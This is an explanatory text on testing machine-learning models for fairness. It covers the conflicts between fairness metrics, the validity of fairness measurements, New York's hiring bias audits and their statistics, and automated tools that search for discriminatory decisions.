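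These theorems rule out exact equality on all the measures at once, but they do not imply that narrowing one gap always widens another. Suppose the first group in the example still has a PPV of 75% and a false positive rate of 20%, but the model starts out much worse on the second group, catching 120 of the 200 true cases and wrongly flagging 280 people. Better data then let the developers reduce the wrong flags.

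| Wrong flags in second group | PPV | False positive rate | PPV gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 30% | 35% | 45 points | 15 points |
| 160 | 43% | 20% | 32 points | 0 |
| 40 | 75% | 5% | 0 | 15 points |

Both gaps narrow as the number of wrong flags falls from 280 to 160. Below 160, closing the PPV gap reopens the other gap. Amsterdam faced this kind of conflict when it reweighted its data.

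Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived a general rule for scores that are calibrated across the population as a whole:

$$\delta_C + \delta_B = MSE \times \big[\Pr(G=1 \mid Y=1) - \Pr(G=1 \mid Y=0)\big]$$

Here δ<sub>C</sub> is a weighted sum of the gaps in outcomes between people of different groups with the same score, and δ<sub>B</sub> is a weighted sum of the gaps in scores between people of different groups with the same outcome. MSE is the score's mean squared error. The bracket measures how much more common one group is among people with the outcome than among people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. At a fixed level of accuracy, reducing one term on the left must increase the other, but a more accurate score lowers their total.

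In experiments on the COMPAS data, techniques for making models fairer tended to reduce one kind of gap but increase another. The techniques also made the models less accurate, which increased the total of the gaps. A small total does not guarantee that each gap is small, because a gap that favours one group can cancel out a gap that favours the other.

### Settling for approximate equality

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) object in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely need exact equality. From five datasets on subjects such as school exams, loans and diabetes, they formed 32 combinations of a prediction task and a protected attribute. For each combination, a program searched for a set of people to select such that about 70% of the selections were right and the false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV were each nearly equal across groups. It found such a set in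 29 of the 32 cases.

The program had access to everyone's true outcome while it searched. Its success proves that nearly fair selections exist, but a model given only people's features may be unable to find them. Bell and colleagues leave that question open. The program sometimes succeeded despite large differences in base rates. It succeeded on a task about travel times, where the base rates of racial groups differed by up to 21 points, but failed on a Ukrainian exam in German, where the rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. Base rates near 50% made success more likely.

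Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero. The results of Bell and colleagues are compatible with this, because gaps of several points allow data that fall well short of either condition.

The permitted gap needs to be chosen carefully, because rates that differ by only a few percentage points can still differ by a large factor. If the model in the worked example improved its PPV from 75% to 90% in both groups and still caught 60% of true cases, its false positive rates would fall to 6.7% and 1.7%. The gap would be only five percentage points, but innocent people in the first group would still be four times as likely to be flagged as those in the second.

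Adding more metrics does not solve the problem either. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that if two groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates, a model can pass any finite list of comparisons between them and still fail another. Each comparison checks one possible difference between the groups, and a finite list always leaves some unchecked. But the failed comparison might involve an obscure combination of features that nobody has reason to care about, so the theorem limits what passing a checklist can prove, but it does not show that every model is unjust.

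### Starting from the consequences

Another reply is that the choice between rates becomes easier once the tester looks at what happens to the people the model flags. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy in which a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is then the penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a COMPAS flag added 12 months to a sentence, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not. If a flag instead brought help with finding work, the same gap would favour black defendants.

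*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) goes further and treats the consequences of a decision as part of the design. The impossibility theorems take base rates as fixed, but people may change their behaviour if the rewards and penalties change. In Penn and Patty's two-stage procedure, an institution first randomises some decisions so that error rates are equal across groups. It then adjusts the stakes for each group, such as the size of a fine, until both groups comply with the rule equally often. The base rates then match, as do all the entries in the two groups' confusion matrices.

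A drawback of this method is that the same decision can carry a heavier penalty for one group than for another. Penn and Patty give income-scaled fines as a familiar example of unequal stakes, but fines that depended on race would be much harder to defend. The method also requires an outcome that people can choose to change, so it might suit a tax authority but would be of little use to a hospital predicting an inherited disease.

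### Whether a metric measures fairness

Even if the standard metrics did not conflict mathematically and a model passed all of them, the tester would still need a reason to think that they measured fairness. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) approaches this problem through the social-science idea of a construct, something that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can. Socioeconomic status is a construct, and income is one imperfect way to operationalise it, or turn it into a measurement.

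Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct because people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. In their view, ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about values. ProPublica's metric reflected the idea that errors should fall equally on both races, while Northpointe's reflected the idea that a score should mean the same thing for both. Arguing about formulas hid the choice between these values from the people the scores affected. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) similarly criticizes later work for concentrating on producing measurements and overlooking the need to define unfairness for the particular setting.

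Jacobs and Wallach offer checks for how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. A tester could apply them to equal false positive rates for COMPAS, after first stating the idea of fairness behind that metric, which is that people who will not reoffend should be equally likely to be flagged as high risk whatever their race.

The metric has face validity, meaning its results look plausible, because rates of 45% and 23% resemble the kind of unfairness people complain about. Its content validity, or how fully it captures the idea, is weaker. The data record arrests, so they count people arrested by mistake as reoffenders and offenders who escape the police as innocent. Group fairness criteria can miss this kind of mismatch between the recorded outcome and the intended one, as *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes and the health-cost example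 illustrated. The metric also doesn't cover whether defendants can contest their scores or whether the courts have treated their group unjustly.

To have convergent validity, a measure must agree with other sound measures of the same construct. ProPublica first found that black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged. When it repeated the comparison counting only scores of 8 or more as flags, they were three times as likely. The disparity was in the same direction both times, but its size depended on the cutoff. Northpointe's measure shows a slight disparity in the opposite direction, but this is not evidence against ProPublica's measure because the two represent different ideas of fairness.

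A more serious problem is poor discriminant validity, which means that a metric also responds to something other than the construct it is meant to measure. Suppose everyone in two groups of 1,000 people has either a 70% or a 30% risk of reoffending, and a model that predicts these risks exactly flags everyone at 70%. The first group has 500 high-risk members and the second has 200. The false positive rates are 30% and about 10%, even though the model treats any two people with the same risk identically. The gap comes from the difference in how risk is distributed within the groups.

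Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel made this a central objection to error-rate definitions in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They also criticised the other standard definitions. A lender could keep its scores calibrated while deliberately ignoring information that would help creditworthy members of a minority. Leaving out a protected attribute can also make scores misleading, for example when women reoffend less often than men with similar records. In ProPublica's data, 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of men.

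A metric has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that are not used to calculate it, such as which innocent defendants stay in jail before trial. The COMPAS figures cannot show this, because a judge may ignore the score. A related check is whether the metric supports wider hypotheses about the construct, for instance that unequal flagging reduces trust in the courts. Testing that hypothesis would require evidence about how defendants experience the system.

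Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the metric. The gap in the COMPAS table would close if the county flagged another 318 white defendants who would not reoffend. The model would then pass, although no black defendant would be better off.

### Why European law resists automation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that European equality law does not provide a definition of fairness that would let testers avoid these arguments. By design, the law has no fixed framework that a program could apply to every AI system, because judges interpret discrimination in context. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that whether a practice that disadvantages a group has an objective justification depends on all the circumstances of the case. For example, a strength test that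 excludes more women than men might be justified for firefighters and unlawful for office clerks, even if the selection rates are the same for both jobs.

No fairness metric can reliably determine whether a practice is legal, because a lawful practice can fail the metric and an unlawful one can pass it. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) nevertheless describes metrics as valuable for identifying risks. Wachter and colleagues also want developers to build fairness into automated systems as far as possible, with consistent procedures for assessing discrimination that leave interpretation to judges.

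Newer legislation has not supplied a formula either. The EU's obligations for many high-risk AI systems apply from December 2027, but according to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), the rules leave the choice of bias metric to providers, standards bodies and, ultimately, the interpretation of discrimination law. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that the reasoning of Europe's highest court, like fairness metrics, often leaves normative assumptions implicit.

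### Disagreement about the oracle

A court can settle a dispute within its jurisdiction, but a company that sells software worldwide may have no such authority to appeal to. In *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) argue that fairness testing presents Western ideas of equity, harm and demographic categories as universal, and that communities may disagree about the oracle itself. For example, an oracle might require a model's behaviour to be fully transparent, while a community may not want its collectively owned knowledge disclosed. Barcomb and colleagues would record such a conflict as part of the test's findings.

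Barcomb and colleagues also want communities to be able to refuse a system altogether. Amsterdam's advisory council raised that objection when it called for an end to Smart Check, and a metric that compares groups within a system cannot measure it. Barcomb and colleagues offer a research agenda without experiments, and they do not explain what a tester should do when two communities' requirements are incompatible. Somebody still has to decide, and involving more people may clarify the disagreement without resolving it.

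### Whether a partial definition is better than none

An incomplete definition of fairness can still be better than none, because it can reveal a disparity that needs explaining. The COMPAS case supports this. Without a precise rate to calculate, ProPublica could not have shown that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged, and Northpointe could not have given a precise answer.

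The reply is less convincing when an organisation treats a passed test as proof of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach warn that labelling a system "fair" may lead people to adopt it without scrutiny. An organisation can also do harm by adjusting its model until it passes, for example if the adjusted model wrongly flags more white defendants. In such cases a partial definition could be worse than none, because without one people would at least know that nobody had settled whether the system was fair.

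The tester's wording therefore matters a great deal. A judge or a defendant can question a specific result, such as "Among defendants who did not reoffend, the model flagged 45% of black people and 23% of white people". If the tester reports only that the model passed or failed its fairness test, they can't tell which definition of fairness the tester chose.

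## Running a fairness test and setting a pass mark

A tester who has chosen a definition of fairness still has to decide whom to compare, on what data, at what cutoff, and how large a gap counts as failure. Any of these decisions can turn a pass into a fail. Hiring is a good example because American regulators have long compared the share of each group that an employer selects, and New York City has required employers to test automated hiring tools this way since July 2023. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) calls the test a bias audit and requires an independent auditor to carry it out.

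### Which groups to compare

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

The auditor calculates the impact ratio for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. The combinations can expose disparities that separate comparisons hide, as Hans de Zwart warned in Amsterdam. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) illustrates this with an imaginary tool that screened 2,571 applicants. The ratio for all women was 0.98, but some of the combined groups had lower ratios.

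| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Finer groups are also smaller, which makes their ratios unstable. If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, that group's ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. The city lets auditors exclude a group from the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they publish its size, its selection rate and their reason for excluding it. This avoids some false alarms, but it also excludes the groups the employer has the least data on.

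### Finding out who belongs to each group

The tester can compare groups only if someone has recorded who belongs to each, and some applicants will decline to say. The city's imaginary tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, and the ratios leave them out. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) bars auditors from inferring the missing data. Wrong guesses put people in the wrong groups, which usually makes a real difference between the groups look smaller.

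EU data protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnicity, religion or health unless an exemption applies, such as explicit consent. The prohibition does not cover sex or age. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exemption for developers of high-risk systems who strictly need the restricted data to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

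### Data and cutoff

The test data should represent the people the model will be used to assess. New York City requires records from the tool's actual use, but accepts other test data when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. The city doesn't define statistical significance or say what makes test data adequate. Several employers may pool their records, which gives the auditor more data but can hide a problem at one employer. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.5 could publish a pooled ratio of 0.95 if the other employers had enough applicants.

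Many tools produce a score, and the employer decides how high a score an applicant needs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job.

| Cutoff | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 |
| 70 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

A fairness test run at a cutoff of 60 would mislead an employer that interviews only people who score above 80. The tester should therefore use the cutoff that will apply in practice, or report results at several cutoffs if it varies.

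For tools that score applicants, New York's audit instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Half the men and half the women could be above the median, giving a ratio of 1.00, even if everyone in the top tenth were a man. The paper *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this metric cannot reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores, and finds the same weakness in data from a real recruitment tool.

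### How large a gap counts as failure

The best-known pass mark is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. An impact ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. This is a rule of thumb for deciding which gaps need explaining. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can also matter if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may mean little if it is based on only a few people.

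For example, a tool selects 60 of 200 women and 100 of 250 men. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 0.75, which is below the mark. The tester then asks how easily chance could produce such a gap if the tool were equally likely to select men and women. The usual measure divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance alone:

$$z = \frac{p_m - p_w}{\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_m}+\frac{1}{n_w}\right)}} = \frac{0.40-0.30}{0.045} \approx 2.2$$

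Here *p*ₘ and *p*<sub>w</sub> are the selection rates for men and women, *n*ₘ and *n*<sub>w</sub> are the numbers who applied, and *p̄* is the overall selection rate, about 36%. By convention, testers treat a *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction as statistically detectable, because chance alone would produce one less than 5% of the time. A *z* of 2.2 exceeds that threshold.

If the tool had selected 6 of 20 women and 10 of 25 men, the rates and the impact ratio would be the same, but the standard error would be 0.144 and *z* only about 0.7. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

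| | 450 applicants | 45 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| *z* | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 95% interval for the gap | 1 to 19 points | −18 to 38 points |
| 95% interval for the impact ratio | 0.58 to 0.97 | 0.33 to 1.71 |

The intervals show roughly which underlying values are compatible with the data. The smaller test does not show that the tool is fair, since its results are compatible with anything from a large advantage for women to a very large one for men. The larger test provides good evidence of a gap, but the true impact ratio could still be on either side of 0.8. We know how the tool treated these 450 people, so the uncertainty is about how it would treat the next 450.

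The four-fifths rule and the significance test can also give conflicting results. In the city's imaginary data, the ratio for Native American women is below 0.8, but a comparison with white men gives a *z* of only 0.9. The ratio for black men is just above 0.8, yet their *z* is about 2.5. A tester who used only the four-fifths rule would investigate the result for Native American women and overlook the one for black men, where the evidence of a disparity is stronger.

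The impact ratio can also understate disparities when a tool selects nearly everyone. If the tool accepts 98% of men and 92% of women, the ratio is 0.94, although women are four times as likely to be rejected. When rejection is the main harm, the tester should compare rejection rates too.

A pass mark should therefore state both how large a gap is tolerable and how much evidence the tester needs. One rule would fail a tool if its impact ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is beyond 1.96. Under that rule, the tool would fail the test with 450 applicants, but the tester would reach no conclusion from the one with 45. This puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects unfairness, so a company could avoid failing by testing very few people. A stricter rule would pass a tool only if the whole interval for the impact ratio lay above 0.8. The tool would not pass either test under this rule, which gives the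 company a reason to collect more data.

The tester should also work out in advance how many people the test needs. If a tool's true selection rates were 40% for men and 30% for women, a test on 250 men and 200 women would detect the gap about six times in ten. Detecting it eight times in ten would take about 360 people of each sex.

### What New York's audit leaves out

Local Law 144 requires a yearly audit and a public summary of the results, but sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may be breaking laws against discrimination. The required calculations do not cover age or disability. Like demographic parity, they do not use true outcomes, so they cannot reveal unequal error rates.

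*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law does not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. This matters if recruiters overrule the tool. Employers can also avoid the audit if the tool's output is one of several criteria, weighs no more than any other, and is not used to overrule other conclusions.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit (2024-N-6) that called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the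 agency responsible.

According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, their data and methods, the independence of the auditors and the publication of results. They were not findings of discrimination. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review cannot show how many employers ignored the law completely. The agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells help with these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

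### Federal policy on unintended discrimination

The impact ratio comes from disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, which requires no intent to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing rules against unintended discriminatory effects, and the Transportation Department rescinded its own rules in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

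That same month, the Justice Department concluded that the Uniform Guidelines' approach to disparate impact was inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, scheduled a final rule for November 2026 to rescind the parts of the guidelines that interpret the law, the National Law Review reports. In December the commission voted to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). New York's bias audit takes its categories from those reports, so the city may eventually have to define its own.

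These changes do not repeal Title VII's disparate-impact provision, which workers can still use in court. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders dispute the Justice Department's reading and argue that Supreme Court decisions allow the provision to be enforced as written. Some states are strengthening their rules instead. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect since January 2026, and that a new Connecticut law lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing. Employers therefore still have legal reasons to run the test.

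### Choosing the result after seeing the data

With so many choices, a developer who wants a pass can often find one. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) compare this with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They describe two versions, in which the developer searches through either groups or metrics.

Searching through many groups can turn up apparent bias by chance. In one simulation, 100 people had 1,000 randomly assigned characteristics, and the algorithm was equally accurate for everyone, yet it appeared biased on some characteristics. New York's audit has the same problem. The city's imaginary data contain 14 combinations of sex and race, so an auditor would compare 13 of them with the most selected one. If the tool treated everyone alike and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 49% chance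 that at least one *z* went beyond 1.96.

A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. With 13 comparisons, *z* would have to exceed about 2.9, and the result for black men would no longer be statistically significant. But a company could also abuse the correction to hide a racial disparity, by testing race alongside many irrelevant characteristics. Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on American medical survey data to predict how much care patients would use. For race, the gap in true positive rates was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After they corrected for all 134 characteristics in the data, the interval included zero.

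Searching through metrics is harder to correct for, because different metrics can give different results even when none of those results is due to chance. In the medical data, four of 12 metrics pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against black people. A developer could report whichever suited the company. A developer could also choose a favorable cutoff, since the hiring tool above passes the four-fifths rule at a cutoff of 60 and fails it at 70.

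The best defence is to fix the groups, metric, cutoff, data and pass mark before running the test, give reasons for each, and file the plan with a neutral party. If the plan names black and white men as the only comparison, a *z* of 2.5 counts as evidence, and nobody can weaken it later by adding more comparisons. Testers should still look for unexpected disparities, as the reporters did with parents in Amsterdam, but they should label those findings exploratory and check them on fresh data. A plan cannot make a poor metric appropriate, and it offers little protection if the developer has already seen the results.

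Many practitioners do not yet work this way. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people who build AI systems. A minority equated fairness with overall accuracy, including one who said of a Covid-19 dataset that a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. A model that was correct for 90% of a majority group but only 50% of a smaller group making up a fifth of the data would meet that standard, with an overall accuracy of 82%. Another participant compared false positive rates between groups, but elsewhere treated the F1 score, a standard measure of predictive performance, as a main fairness metric. Ten of the 26 said their fairness requirements were not officially documented, which makes it hard to check later whether a team chose its pass mark before or after seeing the results.

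## Searching automatically for discriminatory decisions

A fairness test on recorded cases covers only the combinations of features in those records. Adult, a US census dataset often used to try out fairness tools, has 45,222 usable records, but its features could combine in about 4.8 billion ways, according to *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025). A model might treat men and women alike in every recorded case but differently in combinations nobody has recorded. A program can easily generate the missing combinations, but judging the model's outputs for them is harder because nobody knows the right decision for an applicant who doesn't exist.

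### An oracle without labels

Metamorphic relations get round this by comparing a program's outputs with each other. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 still knows that it must equal the sine of π − 1.3, so a program that gives different answers for the two is wrong. For fairness, the simplest relation is that changing only the protected attribute should not change the decision:

$$h(x, a) = h(x, a') \quad \text{for every } x$$

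Here *h* is the model's decision, *a* and *a*′ are two values of the protected attribute, and *x* is everything else in the record. If the model rejects a man's loan application but approves the same application with the sex changed to female, it violates the relation, whichever decision was right.

This is a narrow form of individual fairness. Two people count as similar only if their records match in everything but the protected attribute, so the tester doesn't need a way to measure the distance between people. The definition differs from counterfactual fairness because swapping the protected attribute leaves schooling, income and everything else unchanged.

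Seca distinguishes properties that a correct program must have from properties that its users expect. A program that breaks a necessary property contains a fault, while one that breaks an expected property does something its users did not want. The swap rule is an expected property. A model may learn from its training data to use sex without containing any programming error, so somebody has to decide that it should not use sex before a changed decision counts as a bug.

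### Estimating how often the swap matters

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination*, turned the relation into a tool called Themis. The user supplies the program, a list of its features with their permitted values, and an acceptable margin of error. Themis then works as follows:

1. It picks a random value for every feature, which produces an artificial applicant.
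2. It runs the model on that applicant and on copies with the other values of the protected attribute.
3. It counts the applicant as a violation if any copy gets a different decision.
4. It repeats this until the margin of error is small enough, and reports the share of applicants who were violations.

Suppose Themis generates 10,000 loan applicants and the swap changes the decision for 500 of them. The rate *p* is 5%, and the margin of error at 95% confidence is

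$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.004$$

where *r* is the number of applicants generated. The rate is therefore 5%, give or take about 0.4 percentage points. A tester content with a margin of one point would have needed only about 1,800 applicants.

That margin covers only the random error from sampling generated applicants. Themis gives each permitted value of a feature the same chance, but real applicants aren't spread evenly across those values. Suppose there are ten income bands, and the model's decision depends on sex for half of the applicants in only one of them. The rate among generated applicants is then 5%, whichever band it is. If half of the real applicants in that band are affected too, the rate among all the lender's real applicants would be 20% if the band contains 40% of them, but 0.1% if it contains 0.2%.

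Themis lets testers run the swap on the lender's own records instead. This gives a better estimate for current customers, but it can miss discrimination against people who have not yet applied.

The 5% also doesn't show which sex the changes favoured. If all 500 favoured men, the model's approval rate would be five percentage points higher for generated men than for generated women. If 250 favoured each sex, the approval rates would be equal and a test of demographic parity would find no gap. Galhotra and colleagues proved that, over the same inputs, the gap between groups can never exceed the swap rate. In one of their experiments, a decision tree trained to avoid a gap between men and women still changed its output for more than 11% of individuals when only gender changed.

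Violation rates for different attributes are also hard to compare. An applicant counts as a violation if any alternative value of the attribute changes the decision, so an attribute with six values has more chances to produce a violation than an attribute with two.

### Searching near known violations

Random sampling wastes most of its runs when violations are rare. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, introduced Aequitas, which starts at random but then concentrates on places where it has already found something:

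1. It generates random applicants and swaps the protected attribute, keeping those whose decision changes.
2. It takes one of these applicants and changes another feature by a single step, such as age from 42 to 43.
3. It swaps the protected attribute again and records the new applicant if the decision still changes.
4. It continues from the altered applicant, and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of step that have produced violations.

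The method works because a small change in the input rarely changes a model's output much, so inputs near one violation are often violations too.

Udeshi and colleagues tested Aequitas on six models that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For a model designed to be fair, about 70% of the inputs from the best version of the search were violations, compared with 3.5% of random inputs. From repeated random sampling, they estimated that about 3.9% of all possible inputs were violations. The 70% therefore reflects where Aequitas searched, and reporting it as the model's rate of discrimination would overstate that rate by a factor of about 18. For a standard model of the same type, only 1.2% of the inputs from the search were violations, compared with 0.2% of random inputs.

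If the random first stage finds no violations, that is evidence that they are not common, but it does not rule out rare ones. If 1% of possible inputs were violations, 300 random applicants would include at least one about 95% of the time. If only one in a million were, even 1,000 random applicants would almost certainly include none.

Aequitas can also add some of the violations to the training data and retrain the model. Retraining cut the estimated share of violations by 43% on average, and from 3.9% to 2.9% for the model designed to be fair. The new training examples need labels, which Udeshi and colleagues suggest choosing by majority vote among several models. But the vote could repeat the bias if those models learned from the same biased records.

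### Steering the search with explanations and gradients

Software testers have long used symbolic execution to reach parts of a program that random inputs miss. Suppose a lending program approves anyone who earns over €30,000 and has missed fewer than two payments. A symbolic execution tool runs the program on an applicant who earns €40,000 and has missed one payment, and records the conditions that the applicant met. It then reverses the condition on missed payments and uses a solver to find an input that fits the new list, such as an applicant who earns €40,000 and has missed two payments. This input takes a different path through the program.

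A trained model often has no such readable conditions. Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, obtained substitutes from LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour nearby. They turned the explanations into a small decision tree and reversed its conditions one at a time. Until it found a violation, the search reversed conditions in which the tree had high confidence, to reach new regions. It then reversed a low-confidence condition and kept the rest, because that change was less likely to remove the violation.

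Agarwal and colleagues reported 3.72 times more successful test cases than Themis across 12 benchmarks. On average, 30.3% of their inputs were violations, against 6.4% for Themis, a success rate about 4.7 times as high. Each benchmark paired one of eight datasets with a protected attribute, and every model was a logistic regression, a fairly simple type. The results varied widely. For sex in the Adult data, the new method found 462 violations in 1,000 inputs, while Themis found one in 990. For age in a fraud dataset, the new method found none and Themis found three.

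The comparison is also a little unfair to Themis, which samples evenly because it is estimating how often violations occur. If violations are rare, few of its samples should reveal one. A directed search is better for producing examples that a developer can study.

Later methods use information from inside the model. ADF, from 2020, uses gradients, which show how much a slight change in each feature would alter a neural network's output. It starts with a real record and its swapped copy and changes their other features in the direction that should push one across the decision boundary, between approval and refusal. Once the two decisions differ, ADF searches for more violations nearby by changing the features with the smallest gradients, since these changes are least likely to change either decision. The gradients can shrink almost to zero, which leaves the search without a direction. According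 to *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a successor called NeuronFair reduces this problem by targeting the neurons most involved in biased decisions.

### Tools of 2025 and 2026

Recent tools mostly refine these ideas. Du and Chen's CausalFT extends existing search tools. It uses the training data to estimate which other feature the protected attribute influences most, such as marital status for age. During the search, it lets the two applicants in a pair differ in both features and changes only the remaining ones. It then looks for real records that differ from the generated applicants only in the protected attribute, so that the reported violations still fit the original definition.

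Du and Chen tested six search tools with and without CausalFT, allowing each 10,000 generated inputs. ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair use the model's internals, while SG, ExpGA and BREAM use only its outputs. SG combines symbolic execution with local explanations, as Agarwal and colleagues did. The table gives the percentage of inputs that were violations for gender in the Adult data.

| Tool | Neural network | Neural network, with CausalFT | Random forest |
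|---|---|---|---|
| ADF | 27.2 | 28.4 | 15.5 |
| EIDIG | 30.8 | 30.1 | 16.7 |
| NeuronFair | 32.5 | 36.1 | 17.9 |
| SG | 22.6 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| ExpGA | 26.7 | 24.9 | 15.3 |
| BREAM | 25.0 | 26.6 | 17.3 |

Access to the model's internals helped with the neural network, though ExpGA nearly matched ADF without it. The advantage largely disappeared with the random forest, a model made of many decision trees. Random forests have no gradients, so Du and Chen had to adapt the three methods that use internals to rely on a measure of each feature's importance instead. CausalFT improved the results in 93% of 1,296 comparisons across all their datasets, models and measures, though often by only a few points.

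Other tools are designed to search faster or more thoroughly. *Approximation guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (2024) approximates the model with decision trees and draws test cases from their branches, which made it 3.42 times as efficient as ExpGA. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) applies symbolic execution directly to the neural network instead of to an approximate explanation. A model may still contain violations that a search does not find.

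These comparisons favour tools that find many violations, but a large number may come from one defect. If a model penalises women in a single income band, a search could report thousands of applicants from that band, and fixing one rule would remove all of those violations. A tool that found five violations with five different causes might be more useful. The counts also give little information about groups. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out that such methods typically report that discriminatory cases exist without testing whether group disparities are statistically significant.

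### Applicants who could not exist

A generator that picks each feature separately can produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The swap can also create unrealistic people. The Adult data record whether someone is a husband or a wife, so changing only "male" to "female" in a husband's record produces a female husband. The dataset has almost no examples of female husbands for the model to learn from, so its decision about one may reveal little about how it treats women.

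*TabChange* (Dahal, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) extracted common patterns from each dataset and measured how often altered records still fitted them. In the COMPAS data, at least 99% of records still fitted after a plain swap of race or sex. In a German credit dataset, only 45% did after a swap of sex and 43% after a swap of age. That test used just 200 records, and some of the patterns may have been coincidences, but the difference suggests that testers should check each dataset before relying on the swap.

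TabChange simply swaps the protected attribute's value when the attribute is only weakly related to every other feature. Otherwise, it trains a neural network to describe a person without revealing the attribute, then rebuilds the record with the new value. For sex in the Adult data, 99.8% of the rebuilt records fitted the patterns in the data. The rule for choosing between the methods is imperfect, because it selected the simple swap for the credit data, where most of the swapped records did not fit.

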